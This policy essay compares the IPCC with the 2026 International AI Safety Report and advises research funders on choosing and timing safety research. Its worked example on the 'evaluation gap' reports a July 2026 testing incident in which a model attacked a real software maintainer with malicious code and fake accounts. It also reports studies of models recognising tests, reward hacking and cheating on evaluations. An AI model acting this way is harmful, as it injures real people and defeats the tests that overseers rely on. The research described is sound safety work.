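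The rule against prescribing policy has little effect on steering that needs no recommendation. Governments steered research on 1.5 °C by asking the IPCC a question with a deadline. The 2.6 pathway drew attention to bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) because every model that reached the pathway used it. A small community of modellers also influenced which kinds of solution Working Group III could compare. A ministry could respond to a neutral sentence about missing evidence by commissioning research to support its own diplomacy.

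A recommendation is easier to contest than these subtler influences, because its authors must defend it and delegates can object to it in the plenary. Few delegates will look inside a model for its assumption about the future price of carbon. The ban on prescribing policy therefore works best against the most visible kind of steering. Mahony suggests that the IPCC should aim to widen the range of solutions it considers, even if that makes it somewhat less neutral. For research, that would mean asking, before listing a gap, whether it would still look urgent under a different model of how the world could change.

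## What does the International AI Safety Report tell a research funder?

A programme officer can find the knowledge gaps in the 2026 International AI Safety Report within minutes. Fifteen of its sixteen sections, including all eight on particular risks, contain a passage headed "Evidence gaps". Bengio and colleagues write in the introduction that they identify these gaps "to guide future research". A reader of Working Group I's volume of AR6 has to collect the equivalent statements from the chapters.

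The governments that met at Bletchley had asked for "areas of research priority", which are slightly different from research gaps. A gap becomes a priority only when someone judges that it matters more than other gaps. The 2026 edition lists many research gaps but contains very few such judgements.

### How the report presents its gaps

Most sections open with key information, then cover news since the January 2025 edition, evidence gaps, possible mitigations and "challenges for policymakers". The passages on evidence gaps are usually a paragraph or two long and rest on evidence published before December 2025.

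Most of the challenges the report describes for policymakers are trade-offs. For example, a government that stops AI systems from answering questions about hacking may also hinder the people who defend networks. In two sections, the difficult choices include research funding. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers must decide whether and how to support research on technical safeguards, and whether to fund measures that help society withstand AI-related harm. They leave these decisions to governments, which is consistent with their rule against policy recommendations but gives a funder little help.

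The International AI Safety Report doesn't always keep to its rule against giving advice. Its section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, says that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks". Few people would object to this, but if the sentence had been in an IPCC summary, a delegate would probably have asked for more neutral wording.

### The evidence dilemma

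Bengio and colleagues organise the report around what they call the "evidence dilemma". General-purpose AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, and may find them hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. One reason the report covers only emerging risks is that the dilemma is worst where scientists know least.

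American officials faced both parts of this problem with climate change, but AI changes much faster. The report cites an estimate by Kwa and colleagues that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. If that continued, agents could handle tasks about eleven times as long at the end of a two-year research grant as at its start. By contrast, the ice2sea team expected its sea-level projections to stay useful for about five years.

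Research helps with the dilemma only if the results arrive before the government makes its decision. Paying for research can look like a way out even when they don't, because it costs a government little and commits it to nothing. This is also why Pielke distrusted the American climate programme.

AI companies already have some of the missing evidence, such as what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, but they keep much of it private. This lack of public information is the main gap in the report's section on how developers build AI systems, above all for systems that companies use only internally. A grant can't close that gap unless a company cooperates. Disclosure rules might, and the European Union and California have begun to introduce some, though Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to judge their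 effects.

Other gaps come from a lack of scientific understanding, and research funding is the obvious remedy. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. They also can't give the numerical safety assurances that regulators often demand in older safety-critical industries. University researchers can work on both problems, but at a disadvantage to the companies. If costs keep growing at the present rate, the most expensive training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, so an independent team can't repeat them to see which technical decision made a difference.

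### Could AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

The main gap in the section on biological and chemical weapons is between what models can do in tests and how much danger they add in practice. Models do very well in the tests. For example, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. But making a weapon also takes equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much these requirements still hold novices back.

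The most direct way to find out is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with an AI model and how well they do it with, for example, only the internet. Because researchers cannot legally ask volunteers to make a weapon, they use harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as synthesising a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Early studies found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small, their participants may have been unrepresentative, and the models they tested were soon out of date. A more recent study, which Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4, found that AI without safeguards helped substantially.

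Bengio and colleagues explain why this gap persists. Uplift studies are rare and expensive. Researchers who run one or publish its results may break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Much of the relevant data is classified, and developers sometimes withhold sensitive results. Most evaluations also examine one tool at a time, while a real attacker might combine several.

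This passage therefore gives a funder a method and good reasons to expect legal trouble. Before paying for an uplift study, the funder would have to settle who may read the results and find out who else is doing similar work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had already helped pay for another study of novices but had not reported the results when the 2026 edition appeared. Chemical weapons may be a better area to fund, because evaluators have given them less attention than biological ones.

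### Has AI made cyberattacks worse?

Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, but they don't know whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe overall. The evidence comes mainly from incident reports and companies that track attackers. A rise in recorded attacks may be due to AI or to better detection. The IPCC has the same difficulty with tropical cyclones, because many storms went unrecorded before satellites.

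The International AI Safety Report concludes that AI has very likely contributed to the recent increase in phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or money. It describes AI's contribution to the theft of data and login details as limited and probably secondary to other causes. The report does not propose a way to separate AI's effect from that of better detection, so a funder would first have to pay someone to design one. Consistent records of attacks, kept for years by the same body, would probably help more than another short study.

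The section also has a gap in measurement. A test can overstate a model's hacking ability if the answers were in its training data, or understate it if the model gets stuck at a point where a human attacker would step in and help. Outside groups have reportedly given some models extra software and found greater hacking ability than the tests before release had shown. A funder could act on this fairly easily by paying outsiders to repeat companies' tests with better tools.

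### Who is losing work?

Studies from Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Others found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady or rose among older workers in the same occupations.

Part of the problem is that data on which workers use AI is scarce, particularly outside the United States. Most researchers rely instead on "exposure", an estimate of how much AI could affect the tasks in a job. But workers in two equally exposed occupations can use AI at very different rates. The report's comparison of adoption between countries comes from Microsoft, which based it largely on Windows users and then adjusted the figures.

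Bengio and colleagues suggest collecting data on how AI affects employment and wages after companies deploy it. This is probably the easiest gap to close. It requires no dangerous experiments, no access to companies' models and no new method, since national statistics offices already survey workers and firms. The AR5 gap on floods was similar, because more river gauges would have addressed it fairly directly. Bengio and colleagues also point to less-studied subjects, such as the new jobs AI creates and how career paths may change. Studies of retraining, a common policy proposal, have produced mixed results.

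### Do safeguards survive a download?

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall every copy, and anyone with enough skill can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. The main evidence gap in the International AI Safety Report's section on such models is whether technical protections against this misuse work in practice.

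OpenAI retrained its own open-weight models for harmful purposes and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. But other researchers have shown that people can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples. It is hard to decide between these conflicting findings because evaluators cannot yet reliably measure how robust a safeguard is.

The International AI Safety Report gives a funder more direction on open-weight models than on most topics. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, which can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. Researchers can study all of this without a company's permission, because the weights are public. Funding a shared test of robustness may be more useful than funding another safeguard, because nobody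 can tell which safeguards work without such a test. The work is also fairly urgent, because the report estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### Rank, cost and method

Bengio and colleagues do not rank evidence gaps across sections, such as missing evidence on jobs against missing evidence on weapons, though they may call one gap "primary" or "main" within a section. They also warn that a risk's inclusion in the report does not imply that it is likely or severe.

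The International AI Safety Report doesn't give the cost of closing any research gap. It describes uplift studies as expensive and mapping how people modify and share open-weight models as requiring "large-scale projects". It does give detailed figures for the cost of building AI. McBean and McCarthy's figure of 25 ship-years was more useful for setting a budget.

The report is more useful on method. It describes uplift studies, data filtering and labour surveys well enough for a funder to draft a call for proposals, but it describes no method in comparable detail for studying the effect of AI on cyberattacks.

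The nearest thing to a ranking is in the conclusion, which lists the gaps that appear repeatedly:

- Developers often can't predict how and why models acquire new abilities.
- Test results don't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.
- For most risks, there is little systematic data on how common and how severe the harm is.
- Nobody knows whether today's safeguards will work on more capable systems.

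A research gap that recurs may deserve more money, because one good answer would help with several risks. Bengio and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but Sandrine Bony and her co-speakers made a similar argument at Bern when they reduced most of the IPCC's key uncertainties to two questions.

The report also includes four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Progress could stall, slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate until AI systems match people at most mental work. The OECD considered all four plausible and gave no probabilities. Funders can use the scenarios to prioritize research gaps. Data on fraud and intimate deepfakes would be useful in every scenario because these harms are already happening. Research on systems that escape human control matters most if progress is fast, but it may need to start earliest,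 so a funder who waits to see which scenario comes true could be too late.

### The report beside an IPCC assessment

The AI report resembles an IPCC assessment in form, but the two differ in ways that affect how a funder should read them.

| Feature | IPCC assessment | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Delegates approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters | Government nominees comment, and the chair and writers decide |
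| Calibrated language | Five levels of confidence, and likelihood terms with stated probabilities | Ordinary words such as "likely", without stated probabilities |
| Frequency | Every five to seven years, with special reports in between | About once a year, with short Key Updates in between |
| Evidence held by companies | Little, because public money pays for most climate research | Much of the evidence on what models can do and how people misuse them |
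| Authors' independence | Scientists whom governments and observer organisations nominate, and who often assess their own field | Writers mainly from universities and non-profits, who often assess their own field, with company staff among the reviewers |

The International AI Safety Report doesn't use a fixed scale for uncertainty, so a funder can't search it for "low confidence" as one can with AR6. When it states that AI has "very likely" contributed to the rise in phishing, one reader may take this to mean 70% and another 95%. But it also explains that the task is clearly within AI's abilities and that several sources report AI being used in real attacks. A funder needs reasons like these to decide what to pay for, and an IPCC confidence label often leaves them out.

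The report's numerical probabilities come from surveys of forecasters. For example, a pilot study asked how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and "superforecasters", generalists skilled at prediction, gave 8%. Such numbers measure disagreement about the future, and a funder can't use them to judge how good the evidence is.

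The report's graph of how models perform on tasks related to biological and chemical weapons relies entirely on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its graph of how often hidden instructions can hijack an AI system also uses figures that developers reported about their own models. Developers have the best access to their models, but they also sell them. A public funder could add the most by funding independent checks of company figures that no outsider has yet checked.

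### Updates between editions

The Key Updates give readers newer facts but may not close gaps in the evidence. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* says that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that it remained uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice. The full edition of February 2026 reached the same conclusion, noting that outsiders had done little to check whether companies followed their frameworks and that there were no standard external audits.

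The "Updates" passages in the full edition are also useful because they show which questions are advancing without a funder's help. Several groups published new research on AI and jobs in 2025, so a funder might reasonably leave that subject to others, or decide that it needs better data more than more papers. But progress on making models robust against the most determined attacks has been slow, despite a great deal of work.

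A funder comparing the two full editions should not assume that a research gap missing from the later one has been filled. The later edition leaves out some unanswered questions from the 2025 edition, such as those about bias and the environment, only because its scope is narrower.

### A second panel with a similar warning

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers some of that ground. Its findings fall into seven domains, including the economy, human rights and democracy, child safety, the environment, and the science and governance of AI. According to the web page for its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

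The panel also describes an "evidence challenge". Policymakers need science to govern AI well, but if they wait until the science is settled, they may miss their chance to act. The brief version on the panel's page leaves out the other half of the evidence dilemma, the danger of acting too early, which Bengio and colleagues stress equally.

Agreement between the International AI Safety Report and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. For a funder, the panel has so far mainly added breadth and a timetable. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its next annual report is meant to inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and it also plans shorter briefs on fast-moving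 issues. Research funded in response to the preliminary report would have to be done very quickly to appear in the next one.

### Priorities in a separate document

AI scientists have also stated research priorities openly, but outside the International AI Safety Report. The Singapore Consensus, which scientists from several countries wrote in 2025, sets out priorities for AI safety research under three headings: assessment (how to measure risks), development (how to build systems that behave as intended), and control (how to monitor systems and intervene once they are in use). The report cites the Consensus six times, mostly as background, and does not adopt its priorities.

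Climate scientists divided the work in a similar way after AR6, when some of its authors, acting as individuals, listed knowledge gaps for the European Commission. Under the rule, scientists in both fields can still give advice, but in a document that governments have not endorsed and that fewer ministers will read.

A funder would benefit from using the two AI documents together. The International AI Safety Report better explains why a question is still open, while the Singapore Consensus lists things to work on. But all three of the Consensus's headings concern AI systems themselves, so someone who planned a programme from it alone could easily overlook the lack of data on jobs, which is about workers and firms.

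### Shared people and paymasters

The people who write about AI safety, supply the evidence and pay for the research form a small group. The UK AI Security Institute provides most of the report's secretariat, gives research grants and produced some of the evidence, including tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers. The writing group includes Nicole Wheeler of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder. According to the Australian government's page on the report, Australia's nominee to the advisory panel, Liming Zhu, is a research director at Data61, part of the national science agency.

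The writers also assess their own work, as IPCC authors do. At least five of the report's graphs come from Epoch AI, a research group that employs one of the writers. Another, on the use of AI agents, comes from a survey led by Stephen Casper, who is also in the writing group. The report mentions building AI systems that can predict but do not pursue goals of their own as one way to prevent a loss of control. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded and leads scientifically, works on such systems.

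The report discloses its contributors' affiliations on its opening pages, and the idea behind LawZero is one research direction among many. McBean and McCarthy had a larger stake in 1990, when they recommended the programmes whose committees they chaired. Still, the people best placed to identify a research gap often want to fill it themselves. A funder can guard against this by asking someone outside the field whether the gap matters.

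Companies fund research too. Besides the uplift study that the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund, Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for work on subjects such as labelling AI-generated media. This money is welcome where public funding is absent. But an industry that funds research on its own products can influence which questions researchers ask, even if it doesn't interfere with their findings.

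Bengio and colleagues list several of these commitments among developments since January 2025, but do not suggest that anyone made them in response to the first edition. They note that known spending on resilience is small compared with investment in AI. In the same period, the UK AI Security Institute awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for projects to protect society's systems from AI-related harm. That total is about 1% of what a leading company spends on computing power to train one frontier model.

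## What should an AI safety funder copy from the climate case?

The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives funders a careful account of what nobody knows, but little help in deciding what to pay for. European Commission officials were in roughly the same position after AR6. Before they drafted the funding calls, the Commission asked 27 AR6 authors to write up the gaps one at a time. That step is the best thing to copy, though the Commission took almost two years to get from the scientists' list to a final programme, and an AI funder would have to do it in weeks.

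A panel could compile the funder's list quickly because Bengio and colleagues have already put most of their research gaps under one heading. Six or eight people could read all the passages in a few days and add details that most of the passages lack, such as a rough price, a guess at the time needed, and a note of whose data or models the researchers would need. The panel should use the notes on data and models to find any gap that only a company can close, remove it from the list, and pass it to whoever writes disclosure rules.

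### Check the gap, then rank it

For its €45 million topic, the Commission required applicants to show that existing research was unlikely to close the gap they proposed to address. AI applicants would find this much harder. A climate team can look up other funders' grants, but companies do much of the competing AI work internally and announce it when they have finished. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI published a study that addressed part of a gap identified in February's report, and a university team applying in April could hardly have known it was coming.

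The funder is better placed than applicants to find out what the main developers and government institutes expect to publish within the year. It can ask them in confidence and let shortlisted applicants change their plans. The Commission's topic has a small precedent for this sort of help. In the text on CORDIS, the Commission encourages applicants who use satellite data to work with projects selected by the European Space Agency, so that they can access the data more easily.

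The Commission is a poor model for ranking research gaps, since neither its scientists nor its officials set out which gaps mattered most. An AI funder can be more open, because the rule against recommending policy applies only to the report's writers. The survey before the Bern workshop showed that the ranking depends on how finely the organisers divide the list, so a funder should settle the divisions before anyone votes, then publish the scores and the reasons for them. The funder's own staff should sign the ranking, because the field is so small that scientists would otherwise be grading their friends' subjects in public.

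### Who asks, and who never gets asked about

The AI report's writers would be wise to keep its rule against policy advice, which stops them from asking for money for their own programmes as McBean and McCarthy did in 1990. A reader who finds such a request next to an estimate of a danger will wonder whether the writers inflated the danger. Writers who want to advise funders can do so afterwards, under their own names, as the AR6 authors did.

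Barring the report's authors from applying for grants would probably be a mistake. The funder would lose many of the best teams, and researchers would have a good reason not to work on the next edition. It should be enough to bar anyone who helps write a funding call from applying to it, and to bar applicants from reviewing proposals.

Research gaps that never make the list are a harder problem. IPCC authors could identify few gaps in areas where nobody had funded research, and the AI report has a similar limitation. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They warn that the risks may differ between countries, but few researchers have studied those differences.

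A funder could set aside perhaps a tenth of its budget for subjects the report doesn't cover. Instead of citing a literature, applicants would need other evidence of a problem, such as complaints to a consumer office or what nurses and teachers have noticed at work. A funder that insists on peer-reviewed evidence may miss such problems. After its false claim about Himalayan glaciers, the IPCC tightened its rules on material from outside peer review. In *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, a case study of whether other fields can borrow the Panel's model, Pearce and Mahony worry that this may exclude knowledge from places "where accredited scientists may have yet to tread". Reviewers will find proposals without a literature behind them hard to judge because they have little to check them against, so the grants should be small and the projects should only have to establish whether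 the problem deserves a full call for proposals.

### Name the decision

An AI research programme could become an excuse for delay, as Pielke thought the American climate programme had. A funder can guard against this by naming, in each call for proposals, a decision that depends on the research, who will make it and by when, and what the decision-maker expects to do depending on the result. Officials won't like committing themselves in advance, but even from a vague reply applicants can learn whether the decision-maker needs a threshold, a rate or a yes or no.

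If nobody can name a decision the research would inform, the funder may still want to pay for it as basic science, but shouldn't present the grant as action on the risk. If there is such a decision, it shouldn't wait for a late result. Governments can act first and revise the rules when results come in, as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

### A worked example: do tests predict behaviour?

For example, Bengio and colleagues write in the report's conclusion that test results don't reliably predict how AI systems behave in use, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". Tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. They also write that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

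For a call this is far too broad. It covers a chatbot that passes law exams and gives poor legal advice, and also a model that behaves well only while someone is checking. The model that behaves only under observation is the bigger worry for safety, because developers rely on tests when they decide what to release. A panel might write the gap like this:

Before release, developers cannot say how often a model will go beyond its instructions in ordinary use, or how much of a good test result is due to the model recognising the test.

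The report's evidence stops before December 2025. Researchers have done a lot of work since then, and the panel next has to find out what it is.

Models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of AI systems at work came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model did best. The next team should know that the answers also depended on which model had written the conversation, which accounted for 11% of the variation. Models from every company tended to rate Claude's real conversations as more like real use than those of its competitors.

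Some of the best evidence on whether models act on what they recognise comes from an accident. Li and colleagues did not measure this, which they call "a nascent measurement problem".

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents can hack. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies problems in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs for its own model, Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Its reasoning referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that the attack did no real-world harm.

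AISI's researchers then rebuilt the episode in a closed simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task works from a running summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 mostly said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would hurt someone. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

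So a model's answers to a questionnaire about its conduct are a poor guide to how it behaves. The mismatch was largest in Mythos 5, but six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they had said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, but their reasoning mentioned much more often that the scenario might be a test of their conduct, compared with only 2% of runs for Mythos 5. The researchers therefore could not attribute the drop to better alignment, meaning that a model reliably acts as its makers intend.

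GPT-6 Astra's result may be wrong in the other direction. In 89% of its runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that its tools were returning fabricated results. It might have attacked less if the internet had looked real. Recognising a test can lower the measured rate of misconduct if the model thinks it is being examined, or raise it if the model thinks its victims are imaginary.

There is also evidence that recognising a test matters less than this suggests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that adding or removing remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models changes their answers slightly at most. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being in a test did change its behaviour, by amounts and in directions that differed between models. These findings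 can both be true, because what a model writes about a test may not be what drives its behaviour. So an evaluator can't fix the problem by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because it mentioned being tested so often.

### Forecasting without a test

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once released. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut them off before an answer, and had a newer model write that answer instead. They then counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared the rates with those after release. Most forecasts fell within two to five times the true rate.

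The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that had appeared with GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to imperfect copies of the tools that ChatGPT uses, and calculate that with a perfect copy the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Across all 20 kinds of behaviour, the method did no better than assuming nothing would change from the previous model, but it did better on the behaviours that changed most.

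The main results cover only single replies in chats, not coding agents or business customers. An agent that spends hours trying to break into a network is very different from a ChatGPT conversation. The method also works best with a company's own logs, though forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats, were still informative.

Others have started to measure how realistic their tests are. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) compared its tests with real coding sessions by AISI's own staff. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how often the model mentioned being tested during safety tests and during real use. The levels were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Loopholes also remain a problem, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability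 tests.

### The question for the call

A funder who had copied the wording of February's report into a call would probably have received several proposals to measure whether models can recognise tests, which Li and colleagues have now done well. What remains open is narrower:

> How accurately can tests before release predict how often AI agents with long tasks and access to outside systems will overstep their instructions in ordinary use? How much of the prediction error comes from agents recognising the test?

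Applicants would have to show that they can get records of real use, whether from a company, a public collection or their own organisation, as Souly and colleagues did. They would also have to separate the effect of recognising a test from the effects of other differences between models. Comparing an old model with a new one can't do this, because the two differ in many other ways. A better design gives the same model the same task twice, with and without the clues that reveal the test, and independently checks that the clues changed whether the model recognised it as a test.

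They would also have to work in a closed environment. This would sacrifice some realism, since open internet access helped make AISI's tests lifelike, but that access also let agents reach real people. According to Anthropic, AISI no longer allows internet access as standard.

The call should state beforehand what would count as an answer. These thresholds are only suggestions, but they start from what OpenAI's researchers have already achieved:

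- The team lodges its forecasts with a third party before the model's release.
- The forecasts beat the assumption that nothing will change.
- Most forecasts fall within three times the real rate, and none is off by more than ten times.
- The method also works on a second developer's model, and on one that came out after the team had fixed the method.

A negative result could be just as useful. If recognising the test shifts a model's measured attack rate by more than the difference between two models, the test can't show which model is safer, and a regulator should stop accepting it as evidence. A study would not count if it showed only that newer models attack less or recognise tests better.

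Evaluators also need to state the number of runs. If they see no attack in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). After 300 clean runs, it could still be 1 in 100, which would mean 10,000 attacks a day for an agent that customers start a million times daily. Ruling out rates above 3 in 100,000 would take around 100,000 clean runs, so the budget has to include a good deal of computing.

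The decision at stake is whether a developer may cite a low score on a behavioral test as a reason to release a model. Before opening the call for proposals, the funder should ask several companies and at least one regulator whether they would act on the result.

### How late would the answer be?

The table's estimates of the delay from evidence to answer depend on these assumptions. AISI opened its systemic safety grants on 15 October 2024 and announced the 20 winners on 3 April 2025, 170 days (about five and a half months) later. The table uses that figure for an ordinary annual call. The other durations are fairly optimistic guesses. The right-hand column describes a standing call that takes its question from one of the report's Key Updates.

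| Step | Annual call, 12-month grants | Standing call, 6-month grants |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence cut-off to publication | 2 months | 1 month |
| Expert panel and drafting | 3 months | ½ month |
| Opening to award | 5½ months | 2 months |
| Contracts and hiring | 1½ months | 1 month |
| Research and writing up | 12 months | 6 months |
| **Total** | **24 months** | **10½ months** |

Counting from 1 December 2025, an annual call would produce its answer around the start of December 2027. If the report keeps its calendar, evidence for the February 2028 edition closes at about that time, so a delay of a few weeks would push the result into the 2029 edition.

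Williams and colleagues studied four models in the GPT-5 series that OpenAI released between August 2025 and March 2026, or one every two and a third months. At that rate, a single company would release about ten models over the full course of the annual call, five of them before the research began. It would still release four or five over the course of the standing call.

The ice2sea project's main result came about six years after the report that identified the gap it addressed. That delay mattered less because the ice sheets were essentially the same in 2013 as in 2007, so a better model of how they flow still applied. By contrast, a finding about how Mythos 5 behaves will be of mostly historical interest by the time a university team publishes it.

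AISI's own investigation is the encouraging exception. AISI published it 87 days after the incident was discovered, about half the time it had taken just to choose its grant winners. Its researchers were already employed, had their tools, and could see the models' full reasoning.

### Faster calls, and what they cost

Shorter grants are the obvious remedy. Britain's 12-month projects on 1.5 °C of warming show that they suit teams that already have the tools and people, as professional AI testing groups do. A professor who has to recruit someone first could not finish in time, so a funder that offers only short grants will keep funding the same few groups. It would also get little research on how AI affects jobs, because researchers have to wait for those effects to happen.

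A rolling call has no deadline, so proposals don't spend months waiting for one. But reviewers never see competing proposals side by side, and decent early proposals can use up the money before a very good one arrives. Releasing the budget quarterly would reduce that risk.

If a funder ties its funding calls to the Key Updates, it can write its rules once and change only the list of questions. That would have suited the evaluation gap, which changed considerably between February and October 2026. The risk is that the funder starts chasing whatever was in the news when the last update came out. A question that returns in every edition, like the missing data on how common most harms are, shouldn't lose funding because an update covered something else.

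None of these makes the delay shorter than the interval between models, so what the funder asks for matters more than how fast it pays. It should pay for methods that other people can rerun. Li and colleagues did this by releasing their benchmark as an open pipeline that accepts new tests and new models. A grant could require the team to repeat its measurement on every major model that appears during the project, and to leave code that a stranger can use.

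Arranging access to company data may save more time than any change to the grant. For the incident study, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each would see the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive parts. AISI is also sharing transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review. A funder could negotiate similar terms once for all its grantees, instead of leaving each university's lawyers to negotiate their own. Companies might refuse, and it would be better to find that out before announcing the call for proposals.

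### Should anyone copy the IPCC?

Governments set up a panel similar to the IPCC for biodiversity in 2012, and Woolhouse and Farrar proposed one for antimicrobial resistance in 2014. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's AI panel already borrow from the IPCC too. Pearce and Mahony think this kind of borrowing is riskier than it looks. They mention doubts about whether small gains in certainty have been worth the years of volunteers' work, and emissions have kept rising since the IPCC was founded in 1988.

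They worry most about relying on consensus. They say AR4 left out rapid ice flow because its authors could not agree on results from a new method. Nearly all the evidence in AI is new, so a body that waited for everyone to agree would leave out most of what matters.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the International AI Safety Report, because its chair can decide without consensus. AR4's omission also helped research funders somewhat, because the authors admitted it and ice2sea followed. Omissions that authors don't disclose are much worse for funders.

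Pearce and Mahony also argue that the IPCC's way of posing the problem had consequences. Its headline findings were about average global temperature, and some scholars think this drew attention away from how people in particular places could adapt. The equivalent in AI is to make everything a question about what the most advanced models can do. The worked example above does this, so it would fund people who test models but nobody who studies the offices and schools that use them. Reserved money would partly address this, and a funder might also rank questions about people separately from questions about models so that they don't compete.

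A more serious difference between AI and climate science is that AI companies control much of the evidence. OpenAI's forecasting study, for example, is based on about 1.3 million conversations that outsiders can't read. An assessment of published AI research will therefore always be incomplete, and the gaps will depend partly on what companies prefer not to disclose.

AI companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them, but they do so voluntarily. Anthropic released its own analysis of the July incident alongside AISI's, and described what its model had done to real people. This kind of analysis is much more like an air accident investigation than an IPCC assessment, because it covers one event with full records and tries to explain the causes within months. An AI safety funder might get more from paying for a standing team to do such investigations than from another literature review,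 though it could use both. Most of the lessons worth copying come from the funders who read the IPCC's reports rather than from the Panel itself, so they apply whether or not AI needs a similar panel.

AISI is in an awkward position because it funds research and also provides most of the AI report's secretariat. According to AISI, its Alignment Project had funded 60 projects by February 2026, and total funding had reached £27 million. The next edition will have to describe the July incident, in which AISI ran the tests, investigated what happened, and was partly the cause because it had left an evaluation open to the internet. The writers control the text, not the secretariat, and AISI opened its first grants before the first full edition came out, so those grants can't have been a response to it. Still, AISI could now help produce a report that identifies a research gap, fund the work to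 fill it, and supply the evidence for the next edition.

An outside panel could choose which of the gaps identified in the report AISI funds research on, which would deal with the worst of the conflict of interest at little expense. Moving the secretariat is harder than it sounds because Mila, which runs the other part of it, is a research institute whose own scientists would be natural applicants for grants.
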